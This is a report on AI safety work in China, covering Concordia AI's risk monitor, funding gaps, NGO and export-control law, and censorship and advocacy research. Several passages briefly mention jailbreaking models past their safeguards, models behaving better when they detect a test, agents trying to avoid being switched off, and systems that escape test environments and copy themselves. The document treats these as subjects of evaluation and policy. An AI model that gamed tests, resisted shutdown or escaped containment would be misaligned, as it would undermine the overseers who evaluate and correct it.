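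Universities do much of the AI safety work in China, which affects how people discuss it. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of human extinction over lunch. The professor said no and seemed surprised that Americans did. He also called *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about a race to superintelligence, too political. Foreign campaigners who look for Chinese campaigners like themselves may miss the academics doing similar research.

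### Concordia AI and its annual report

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and runs it from Beijing, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast, introduces it as an independent organisation, while NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* calls it a consultancy. Both can be true, but neither identifies who pays for its work. Prospective partners have reason to ask, because a consultancy may have clients among the companies whose models it rates.

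Concordia is independent but has worked with state institutions. It and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk framework in 2025 that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend development or deployment.

Much of Concordia's influence abroad comes from explaining China to foreigners. Its first *State of AI Safety in China* report appeared in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where Tse gave copies to other participants. By the time Concordia published the second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), its staff had briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, on the first.

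The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website and covers the year to June 2026. Like earlier editions, it draws on a database of Chinese research on the safety of frontier models. Chinese researchers were producing 50 to 60 such papers a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The monthly average was 26 in the 2025 edition, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025), and nearly 15 in the 2024 edition. The increase is large enough to show that interest has grown, but the number of papers does not show whether companies use the findings.

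Concordia also checks what developers publish. Five of ten leading Chinese companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, compared with three of 13 in the previous edition. Some of that improvement may come from the shorter list of companies, and the five did not necessarily publish results for every new model.

The disclosure rate is much lower when counted by model. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure, and its count includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such tests.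 Its figure is more useful than Concordia's for judging what a customer can expect to find about a particular model, but Concordia's is better for judging whether a company has ever started to disclose.

### How the risk monitor scores models

Concordia runs its own tests on 47 models for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The tests cover five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. In each area, Concordia gives a model a capability score, for how well it performs tasks that could be dangerous, and a safety score, for how well its safeguards hold and how safely it behaves. Each score combines results from several benchmarks.

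A risk index combines capability and safety. A weak model that answers every question about nerve agents may add little danger because its answers are poor. A strong model with the same safeguards is more dangerous and scores higher.

The platform also plots capability against safety, so readers can check models against the "45-degree" principle that safety should improve as fast as capability. Zhou Bowen proposed the principle at WAIC in 2024. The Cognitive Revolution reports that closed models, most of them American, sit on or slightly above the 45-degree line, while open-weight models, most of them Chinese, tend to fall below it. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, found a similar ranking when he tested how easily users could trick models into ignoring their safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to trick, and Chinese models were easier to trick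 than Google's or xAI's.

Concordia AI published two sets of results in 2026 and announced them in its *AI Safety in China* in May and August. In the first quarter, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

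The index has no fixed relation to deaths or damage, so a severalfold rise does not mean that an attack has become several times more likely. The rise also coincided with a new version of the platform, and some of it could come from the change in method unless Concordia ran the same tests on old and new models.

Concordia's earlier results need similar care. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives one-year increases of 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures track the highest risk index any model had reached, which can never fall. A single risky model can raise it even if every other developer's models become safer. During that year, cyberattack risk rose and then fell for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, while the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk.

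The systems Concordia tests can also differ from the ones people use. Where it can, Concordia tests a model through the developer's own API. Chinese consumer apps often add a separate monitor that deletes an answer while the user is reading it, so the app may be safer than the score suggests. An open-weight model may be less safe than its score suggests, because anyone who downloads it can leave out the monitor and remove the model's safeguards. Any model that detects a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

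The monitor is still one of the few public sources that apply the same tests to Chinese and American models. It is more reliable for comparing models within one round of tests than for measuring how fast the danger is growing.

### Who pays for safety research

ChinaTalk argues that a lack of money limits independent safety work in China more than ideology does. It estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and found that independent Chinese groups have "basically no money". A Chinese graduate who worries about AI has few options beyond a poorly funded doctorate or a job at one of a handful of institutes.

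China has 539 billionaires by *Forbes*'s count, so a lack of private wealth does not explain the funding shortage. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 percent of the American total. A corporate donor has more to lose than an individual donor by supporting researchers who might annoy a regulator.

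Health and education received 62 percent of Chinese donations, and scientific research about 10 percent, or roughly $2 billion across all fields. The 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the Party's leadership, which encourages donors to choose causes that officials already approve. Foreign money used to fill some of the gap for Chinese non-profits in general. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many went from 80–90 percent foreign funding to 80–90 percent domestic funding in the years after the Overseas NGO Law.

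The state supports most of the larger institutions. They fund safety work from budgets that also cover model building, industrial policy or other research, so outsiders cannot easily calculate total national spending on it. Some Chinese companies now sell safety testing, which can support work that customers will pay for but not speculative research. According to Concordia's 2024 edition, Chinese experts were already discussing a minimum level of funding for AI safety research.

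The number of papers has more than tripled since then with little philanthropic funding, so ordinary university and laboratory budgets have probably paid for most of the growth. The shortage of independent money may affect what researchers study more than how much research they produce. Researchers who rely on a state employer will find it harder to spend years on a danger that officials do not yet recognise.

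### What these organisations can say

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. If organisations can say only what the state tolerates, their silence about a danger is poor evidence that they consider it unimportant.

The limits can change after publication. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said that all were already public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the company later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases. Governments elsewhere also restrict the disclosure of vulnerabilities, but in this case outsiders lost a source of information on what a Chinese model could do.

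Concordia's work shows that organisations can publish unwelcome findings within the limits. Its publications in Chinese and English say that many Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, and that half of the leading companies reported no safety results. However, these are criticisms of companies, and officials may find them useful. None of the monitor's five areas covers police surveillance or censorship.

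The omission of surveillance may be innocent. Concordia's 2024 edition adopted the scope of the British summit, which had focused on the most capable models, and many foreign safety organisations also leave out surveillance. Outsiders cannot tell whether Concordia avoids a subject or never planned to study it.

Defenders of these organisations reply that officials listen to the people they tolerate. Zhou Bowen's position supports this, because as chair of WG9 he can help turn a research finding into a test that companies must take seriously. But officials who listen may not agree. At WAIC in July 2026, people close to China's regulators told Alvin Graylin that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support and that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects.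 By September the CAC was publicly warning about loss of control, so officials had moved further than he expected, at least in what they said.

Chinese institutes can do more about technical dangers than about the state's own use of AI. They can press for better tests of AI agents or pathogens, and those tests may be included in a standard, but they could not safely publish criticism of political censorship. Human Rights in China can publish such criticism, but it has no seat on the standards committee TC260. An outside actor that relies only on tolerated organisations will learn a good deal about Chinese models but very little about how the police use them.

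## What Chinese law allows foreign organisations to do

Chinese institutes that study AI safety are short of independent funding, but a foreign foundation cannot simply send them a grant. The Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 2017, requires foreign non-profit organisations to go through the police before they work in mainland China or pay anyone there to work for them. Chinese non-profits register with the civil affairs ministry instead. According to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law* (2025), the Ministry of Public Security was the law's main drafter. The legislature's standing committee passed it in April 2016 by 147 votes to one, with one abstention.

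### Opening an office

Article 2 of the law, in the Beijing police's English translation, covers foundations, social groups, think tanks and other non-profits established "overseas", which here includes Hong Kong. Article 3 permits work in fields such as science, education and the economy but does not mention legislation or public policy, so a project on testing AI agents fits the listed fields more easily than one on drafting an AI law.

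An organisation that wants a permanent presence can open a representative office if it has worked abroad for more than two years. It first needs the consent of a supervisory unit, a Chinese state body that oversees the office's work. It then has 30 days to apply to the provincial police, who have 60 days to decide.

Finding a supervisory unit can take much longer, because there is no deadline. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes the difficulty to vaguely defined duties and a fear of liability for what a foreign group might do. Article 40 gives officials some reason to hesitate, since a supervisory unit must review the office's annual reports, guide its work and help the police investigate it. An AI safety group could try the China Association for Science and Technology, an eligible unit.

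Once open, an office must submit its plans and budget for the following year by 31 December. It must send its annual report, with audited accounts, to its supervisory unit by the end of January and to the police by the end of March. The public can read the report on a police website. The office cannot recruit members in China and normally cannot open branches.

Shanghai has made registration easier for technology groups. In January 2026 the Lin-gang Special Area, part of the city's free-trade zone, announced that its own authorities could act as the supervisory unit for organisations in technology and most economic fields. Morgan Lewis reports that Lin-gang also offers help with access to the international internet and refunds half of some costs, up to 2 million yuan for global events. A foreign group that tests AI models could reasonably apply there. The national law still applies in full,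 so registering in Lin-gang gives a group no extra freedom to campaign.

### Temporary activities and university exchanges

Organisations without an office can carry out a temporary activity for up to a year with a Chinese partner. Article 16 limits partners to state organs, officially recognised "people's organisations", public institutions (including state universities) and registered social organisations. Private companies, including safety consultancies registered as businesses, therefore cannot be partners.

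The Chinese partner obtains any approvals its superiors require and then files with the local police at least 15 days before the activity starts. The filing includes a written agreement between the two sides, the purpose and dates of the activity, and the source of the money. After the filing, the police can still stop the activity if they think it breaches Article 5, which protects national security and bans political work.

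Foreign money must go through the Chinese partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. Within 30 days of the activity ending, both sides must tell the police what they did and spent. ICNL, an organisation that tracks laws on civil society, says Chinese social organisations must also report international contacts to the authorities and seek approval for foreign cooperation and donations. The partner therefore does most of the paperwork and takes on much of the risk.

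Article 53 lets foreign schools, hospitals, academic organisations, and research institutes in natural science and engineering work with their Chinese counterparts under other state regulations, without registering or filing under this law. A computer science department clearly benefits. A policy think tank or foundation may not, because Article 2 names both among the organisations that the law covers and Article 53 mentions neither. Even exempt institutions must respect the ban on political activity.

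### Bans and penalties

The law does not define "political activities". A seminar on how to measure whether a model resists shutdown is unlikely to count, while a petition asking the National People's Congress to restrain police surveillance almost certainly would. Paying a Chinese law professor to recommend clauses for an AI law falls in between, and the police would decide whether it counts. The law probably does not apply to a foreign organisation that emails its own comment on a draft rule from abroad, but it probably does if the organisation pays someone in China to prepare the comment. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016) warned that any funding or collaboration in China could fall under the law, even when the recipient is an individual.

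Foreign groups may not solicit donations in China, and the police can warn or suspend a group that does. If a group works without registration or a filing, the police can confiscate money and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to 10 days. Article 46 applies the same penalties to Chinese people and organisations that knowingly cooperate with it. For political activity or spreading "harmful information" that endangers national security, detention can last 15 days, and the ministry can put the organisation on a list that permanently bars it from working in China. The authorities can also deport foreigners who break the law.

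A lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, writing for Conventus Law, confirms that some foreign NGOs have faced penalties but does not name them. The law's best-known public use came after China detained Michael Kovrig in December 2018. Kovrig, a Canadian, worked for the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts. A foreign ministry spokesman said that the group had not registered in China and that its staff would be breaking the NGO law if they worked there. Prosecutors later charged Kovrig with espionage, and he returned home in September 2021, the same day Canada released a Huawei executive. The case was plainly about more than registration, but the group's unregistered status gave officials an immediate justification.

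### Who has registered

Foreign non-profits had 728 registered offices in China in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis. They opened 62 of them in 2025, the most in five years. ChinaFile's *Two Years of Foreign NGO Law* counted more registrations when groups already working in China had to comply with the new law, with 303 in 2017 and 133 in 2018.

Trade and industry associations made up nearly 80 percent of the offices registered in 2021, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022). About half of temporary activities related to education, and Hong Kong organisations started about half of the total. ChinaFile's *Temporary Activities Filterable Table* (2022) lists 4,273 filings between January 2017 and July 2022. ChinaFile then stopped updating its data, so the breakdown by field does not cover the years when AI safety became a subject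 of international meetings.

ChinaFile's summary has no separate field for AI, and a workshop on it could appear under education, science or trade. On 10 March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that arranges talks between Chinese and foreign scientists, held an AI workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai with centres from Fudan and Tongji universities, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026). A Chinese university could host such an event through a temporary filing or, if the foreign organiser counts as an academic organisation, under Article 53.

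The police register also leaves out foreign groups that never found a supervisory unit or partner, and the police have removed some entries. In April 2018 the American Bar Association held a conference in Beijing on China's law against domestic violence, and the police removed its entry in July. They also removed the entry for an AIDS training course that never took place. ChinaFile concluded that local officials could restrict groups and subjects without Beijing writing those limits into law, and that this discretion was deliberate.

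### Secrets, data and sanctions

A correct filing does not protect an organisation from China's security laws. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. It forbids obtaining or illegally providing documents, data or other materials "related to national security and interests" for a foreign organisation, and it does not list these materials. According to Global Times, the Ministry of State Security warned in May 2026 that foreign agencies were targeting Chinese AI and chips, and said their methods included collecting openly available information on a large scale. This could worry a foreign researcher who compiles a detailed database of Chinese laboratories from public sources.

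Recent cases show that Chinese contacts and employees can suffer most. In November 2024 a Beijing court sentenced Dong Yuyu, an editor at a Party newspaper, to seven years for espionage. Police had detained him in 2022 while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined the firm for carrying out foreign-related surveys without approval. A foreign-funded survey of Chinese engineers' views on AI risk could need the same approval.

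The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, protects information on national security, including scientific and technological secrets. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. Work secrets could include an unpublished draft standard or an internal memo to a leader. Foreign partners should therefore not ask to see such a memo to check whether their evidence reached an official.

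Rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in March 2024 allow data from academic cooperation to leave China freely if it contains no personal information or "important data". Most organisations can also send abroad non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure. Sending sensitive personal information, such as health records, requires at least a standard contract or certification, and large transfers need a CAC security assessment. A study of what people tell companion chatbots could easily include sensitive information.

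The term "important data" is vague. The CAC defines it as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked. The 2024 rules reduce the uncertainty by letting organisations treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have notified them or publicly listed it as important. Institutions may still be more cautious than the rules require. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from dissertations, statistical yearbooks and other collections, citing data-export rules.

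The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government punish anyone who directly or indirectly helps to draft, decide or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. A think tank that helps design chip export controls might fit that description. Penalties include visa bans, frozen assets and a ban on dealings with Chinese organisations. In April 2023 the foreign ministry sanctioned the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, over its contact with Taiwan's president, and barred Chinese universities and other institutions from cooperating with it. A foundation that relies on Chinese partners could lose all of them this way, even if its projects in China had broken no rules.

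### The AI export controls of October 2026

Joint research can also involve exporting technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry and MOST proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences to export another 17. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the changes as proposed on 20 November.

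A registration requirement, however, took effect immediately. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, exporters must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. Licensing includes permission to use a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. The requirement also covers exports that were under way on 16 October, so some existing research agreements may need checking. Registration is not a request for permission. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

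Two of the proposed bans could affect safety research directly. One covers models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category than important data. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, another covers systems that are very good at writing malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying themselves. Akin adds that this ban concerns systems able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government networks. Researchers also build tools to measure these abilities. Publishing a paper that reports a model's escape from its test environment would not normally transfer such a system, but sharing an unpublished attack agent built for the experiment might.

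Core technology from the most advanced models would need a licence. Colville lists three alternative criteria: at least 2 trillion parameters, training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations, or a place in the top ten of a Chinese or international ranking. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead links the size threshold to models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, like Colville, treats training data and model size as separate criteria, and its detailed reading of the draft is probably more reliable.

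The draft would not cover research and open-source technology already in the public domain. It also proposes automatic licences for open-source releases and cross-border research, but no one can rely on these yet. The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Colville is unsure whether automatic licensing will only add paperwork or give officials new power over China's open-source developers. The effect on outside researchers may depend on how quickly a Chinese university's lawyers can find out whether a particular tool is on the list.

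### A workshop and a year of research

Suppose a foreign foundation with no office in China wants to fund a two-day workshop on AI agents and a year of related research at a Chinese state university. The research would use open-weight models to test whether agents try to avoid being switched off.

If the research runs from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028 and the workshop takes place in October, the temporary route could work as follows.

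1. The foundation and the university write a description that keeps to technical questions. If they add a session on recommendations for an AI law, the university should ask the police in advance whether it counts as political.
2. The university gets approval from its own leadership and any higher authority. A meeting with many foreign speakers may need separate permission as an international conference.
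3. The two sides sign an agreement covering the budget, publication, data, and who may receive code or model weights.
4. The university files with the local police by 14 February. One filing can cover both parts of the project because the workshop falls within the research year.
5. The foundation pays the grant into the university's registered account. It makes no side payments to individual researchers.
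6. Before sending anything unpublished abroad, the researchers check it against the data rules and the list of controlled AI technologies. A table of test results is likely to be simple. The weights of a model that they have retrained to attack computer networks are not.
7. The two sides send the police a report on activities and spending by 30 March 2028.

If the research takes longer than 12 months, the university must file again. The foundation should also start well before February, because the 15 days apply only to the police filing and the university's own approvals could take months.

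The alternatives differ more in their risks than in the cost of the workshop itself.

| Route | Permission | Time | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered office | Supervisory unit, then provincial police | No limit on finding a unit; up to 60 days for the police | High: premises, staff and annual audit, partly offset in Lin-gang | No unit agrees, or annual supervision narrows the work |
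| Temporary activity | University's approvals and a police filing | At least 15 days after approvals; lasts up to a year | Low to moderate: legal advice and administration | The police stop it, or the university withdraws |
| Direct university agreement | Rules on academic exchange; no NGO filing for eligible institutions | Depends on the universities | Low to moderate | The police treat the foundation as a hidden funder |
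| Event held abroad | Host country's visas and Chinese participants' employers | Several months for travel approvals | Higher travel costs; no office | Key participants cannot come, and the research in China remains unfunded |

The foundation cannot sign the direct agreement, because Article 53 does not cover foundations. It could fund a university in its own country, which would then work with the Chinese one. This is safest if each university pays its own researchers. If the foreign university merely passes the foundation's money to China, the arrangement could look like the covert financing that Article 9 forbids.

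Events held abroad don't require the NGO filing, because the law applies only to activities in the mainland. Tsinghua has held some of its own meetings abroad. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) describes one at the University of Melbourne, co-hosted with universities in Singapore and Hong Kong. The secrets and export laws still apply to what Chinese participants bring with them, and their employers may refuse to let them travel.

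For a first project, the temporary filing is the best choice, because it is the only one of these routes that lets a foundation without an office openly pay for both the workshop and the research. Morgan Lewis also recommends such filings as a way to build a record with a possible supervisory unit before applying for an office. An office makes sense only for a foundation that plans several years of work and already has a state body willing to supervise it. The foundation should let the university judge how much risk to accept, because the university's Chinese staff would still be there if the police objected after the foreign visitors had left.

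## Political limits on advocacy, and what campaigns have achieved within them

A Chinese university may turn down a foreign workshop even though the law allows it, because its staff fear consequences that aren't written in any law. They know which activities have got other people into trouble, but they can't be sure which ones will next year.

The firmest unwritten limit is on organising. Party leaders accept advice from individuals and from institutions they supervise, but they see an independent group that can mobilise people as a potential rival, even if it supports official policy. In 2013 an internal Party directive, Document No. 9, listed the promotion of "civil society" among the Western ideas officials should resist. A petition signed by engineers from ten AI companies would therefore probably alarm officials more than ten critical articles.

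### What censors delete

The best evidence for this distinction comes from deleted posts. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, used software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could read and remove them, then checked whether each post was still online. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from an online game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and randomly selected 127,283 for closer analysis.

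The researchers found 87 surges in posting and traced each one to a real event. They compared the share of posts that censors deleted during a surge with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. When the event was a protest, or involved people or causes that had brought crowds together before, the share deleted rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell by 1 point during surges about government policy and by 4 points during surges about other news.

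Whether a post praised or attacked the government made no measurable difference to its chance of being censored. In three cases of unrest that the researchers examined closely, censors removed about 80 percent of both critical and supportive posts. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10 percent of both. Censors left up a blogger's post that called the one-child policy brutal, but deleted another blogger's post that praised official efforts to compensate people for demolished homes and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou.

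Censors deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist in Wenzhou, from a local website, even though the central government also supported him. King and colleagues think the likely reason was his record as an organiser, since he had founded an environmental group with more than 400 registered members.

The 2013 study could not detect posts that websites had held back before publication. For a follow-up experiment, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the researchers opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, randomly assigning different kinds of posts to the accounts. The results again supported the collective-action explanation. Censors left up criticism of top leaders, and even posts about Tibet and Xinjiang, when no protest was involved.

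The researchers also set up their own website, which only they could use, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Automatic keyword review affected many posts on two-thirds of the sites in the experiment, but it worked poorly, and human censors had to correct it.

Later research supports the finding about organising more strongly than the finding that criticism is safe. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, when the government was asking for criticism. Leaving those posts up is weak evidence of how officials treat unsolicited criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky favour a more conservative version of the original claim. *The Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) finds that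 censors respond differently to complaints about poor public services than to challenges to the Party's right to rule.

The 2011 data also predate Xi's leadership. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes the deletion of WeChat posts about a deadly dam breach in Guangxi, including some from people asking why the dam had failed a year after an expensive safety upgrade. These deletions are compatible with the collective-action explanation, because a disaster can bring angry people together. They also suggest that posts about a serious AI accident might be deleted, at the time when advocates would most want a public discussion of its causes.

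### Shifting red lines and foreign ties

People also censor themselves. A professor, for example, may drop a project on police use of AI without being told to. A study of deleted posts cannot count posts that were never written, and King and colleagues acknowledge that physical violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship are probably the most important things missing from their data.

Unclear rules encourage this caution. In a 2025 survey by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, cited by HRIC, journalists reported being harassed and refused access on a widening range of topics, often with little connection to how sensitive the story was. Loyalty to the Party doesn't guarantee protection from censorship either. In July 2026, a Tencent platform apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's 105th anniversary.

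Foreign contacts make many subjects riskier. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, analysed three years of WeChat posts by the Ministry of State Security and found that the ministry's warnings about foreign intelligence gathering had spread to most areas of everyday life, including dating apps and sea turtles. The minister, Chen Yixin, listed political threats from "hostile forces" first among the risks of AI.

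China Media Project found that sample questions for testing chatbots treat negative international opinion of China as a possible national security risk. If a foreign group publicly shames a Chinese laboratory over its safety record, Chinese researchers who agree may therefore find it harder to repeat the criticism. They would find it easier to cite the same criticism from a Chinese institute's technical report.

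### Travel restrictions on AI researchers

Some AI specialists now need permission to meet foreigners abroad. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* summarises a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had advised leading researchers and executives not to visit the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

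By May 2026 the warnings had become a requirement for some people. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report, says that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any trip abroad. In September Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the requirement had been extended to the spouses and children of some of them. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is unknown. Prominent university researchers have faced similar restrictions for years.

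Separate government rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026), the authorities can block the exit of citizens who have broken technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. People who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. The CAC said the rules did not target ordinary travellers.

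Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Outsiders will only learn how officials use the rules from actual cases. A Chinese safety researcher might reasonably worry that officials would later treat presenting unpublished results at a conference as a technology export.

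Organisers of international meetings can hold more meetings in China and ask Chinese speakers to present only published work. But foreigners face risks there too. Chong also cited Min Zin, an American political analyst whom the authorities detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The US government says China held him improperly, and the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law.

### Two theories of how advocacy works

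Despite these limits, campaigners have sometimes changed Chinese policy. One explanation starts with conflict inside the government. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described China in the 1980s as a system of "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and provinces of similar rank cannot give one another orders, so they have to bargain. Andrew Mertha extended the idea in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), arguing that journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials on the margins of a decision can join the bargaining if they accept its rules and find an agency that needs their help.

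A well-known example is the plan for 13 dams on the Nu River in Yunnan, which developers and local officials backed in 2003. The national environmental agency, which was weak at the time, opposed the plan, and journalists and environmental groups gave the agency arguments and publicity. Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project in 2004. The campaigners could not have blocked the dams themselves, but they strengthened an agency that already opposed the plan.

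Jessica Teets offers a different explanation in *Let Many Civil Societies Bloom* (2013). Under what she calls "consultative authoritarianism", officials learn that independent groups can deliver services and provide useful information. They let these groups work with some freedom while controlling them indirectly, for example through registration and funding. A group gains influence by being useful and loses it if officials decide it has become a threat.

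For AI policy, Mertha's theory suggests looking for disagreements between agencies, such as the one between the CAC and MIIT over how strict the rules should be. Teets's theory suggests offering officials expertise they lack, and it better describes how Concordia AI and the Tsinghua scholars work. Both theories were developed before the Overseas NGO Law passed and Xi moved more decisions into Party commissions. Agencies still compete, but an outsider who takes sides now runs a greater risk.

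### What field experiments have found

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by applying pressure to randomly chosen officials or companies and measuring the response. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests to the websites of 2,103 county governments. They wrote each message as a citizen seeking help applying for *dibao*, a basic welfare payment.

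Some counties received only the request. Others received a version in which the citizen also threatened to organise collective action, threatened to complain to higher officials, or claimed to be a loyal, long-standing Party member. About a third of counties replied to the plain request. Either threat raised the response rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, while claiming Party loyalty made no clear difference. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply in public.

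This result fits the censorship studies well, because the same fear of protest leads censors to delete talk of it and local officials to answer people who threaten it. But the experiment measured replies, not welfare payments, and threatening protest in an online message is far less risky than actually protesting. The experiment also provides no evidence that a minister would respond to a threat as a county official with superiors to fear would.

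A second experiment tested quieter pressure. For *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019), Sarah Anderson, Mark Buntaine and colleagues worked with the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Beijing organisation that rates cities on whether they publish the pollution information that national rules require. The researchers randomly chose half of 50 cities for public ratings.

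The rated cities complied better after a year, and the improvement lasted into a second year when the ratings continued. The researchers found no increase in public or media attention to pollution, and they conclude that the ratings probably worked by making it easier for the central government to monitor the cities. This supports Teets's theory, since the organisation gained influence by giving national officials information they wanted.

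Public complaints can have a larger effect. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) used emissions data from more than 24,000 industrial plants across China. When a plant exceeded its pollution limit, volunteers either complained privately or posted a public appeal to the regulator on Weibo, a social media platform. They made no complaints about a randomly chosen control group of plants.

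Public appeals reduced later violations by about 62 percent, and private complaints had a smaller effect. When the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to some appeals, regulators made more effort. Each volunteer was reporting a measured violation of an existing rule, and none of them was building an organisation or disputing the rule itself, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to keep quiet.

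All of these experiments tested how well officials or companies carried out policies that Beijing had already adopted. They provide no direct evidence on how to persuade national leaders to adopt a new AI policy, and complaining to a higher authority is much harder when the target is near the top. The experiments are more relevant to enforcement. An AI version of the city ratings could compare companies' published safety tests with what the rules require, and Concordia AI already counts the companies that publish results. Such a rating will have more force once China has a mandatory standard for AI agents, because regulators will then have a violation to act on.

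### Three campaigns with foreign support

Experience in other fields gives a fuller picture of how foreign-backed efforts succeed or fail.

Energy Foundation China, a grant-making charity based in San Francisco, is probably the closest model for AI safety funders. It began working in Beijing in 1999 with money from the US-based Packard Foundation. It paid Chinese research institutes to study energy policy and introduced them to foreign specialists. It supported technical work on China's first fuel-economy standards for cars, issued in 2004, and on the Renewable Energy Law of 2005. Its supervisory unit is the NDRC, which also coordinates AI policy.

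Chinese leaders already worried about oil imports and wanted new industries, so they might have adopted similar measures without the foundation's help. The foundation more plausibly affected the policy's design and timing, because its grants paid for analysis that officials could use when they were ready to act.

In the early 2010s several labour groups in Guangdong province, some with foreign or Hong Kong funding, taught migrant workers how to bargain collectively with employers. Zeng Feiyang's centre in Panyu helped workers at the Lide shoe factory win compensation when the company planned to move. In December 2015 police detained Zeng and other activists, and state media accused him of taking foreign money to stir up disputes. In 2016 a court gave him a suspended three-year sentence for gathering a crowd to disturb social order.

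Many of the workers were asking for payments that Chinese law already guaranteed, so the conflict was about more than their goals. This was also true of the delivery riders' conflict, since press coverage helped them win protections while police detained their strike leaders.

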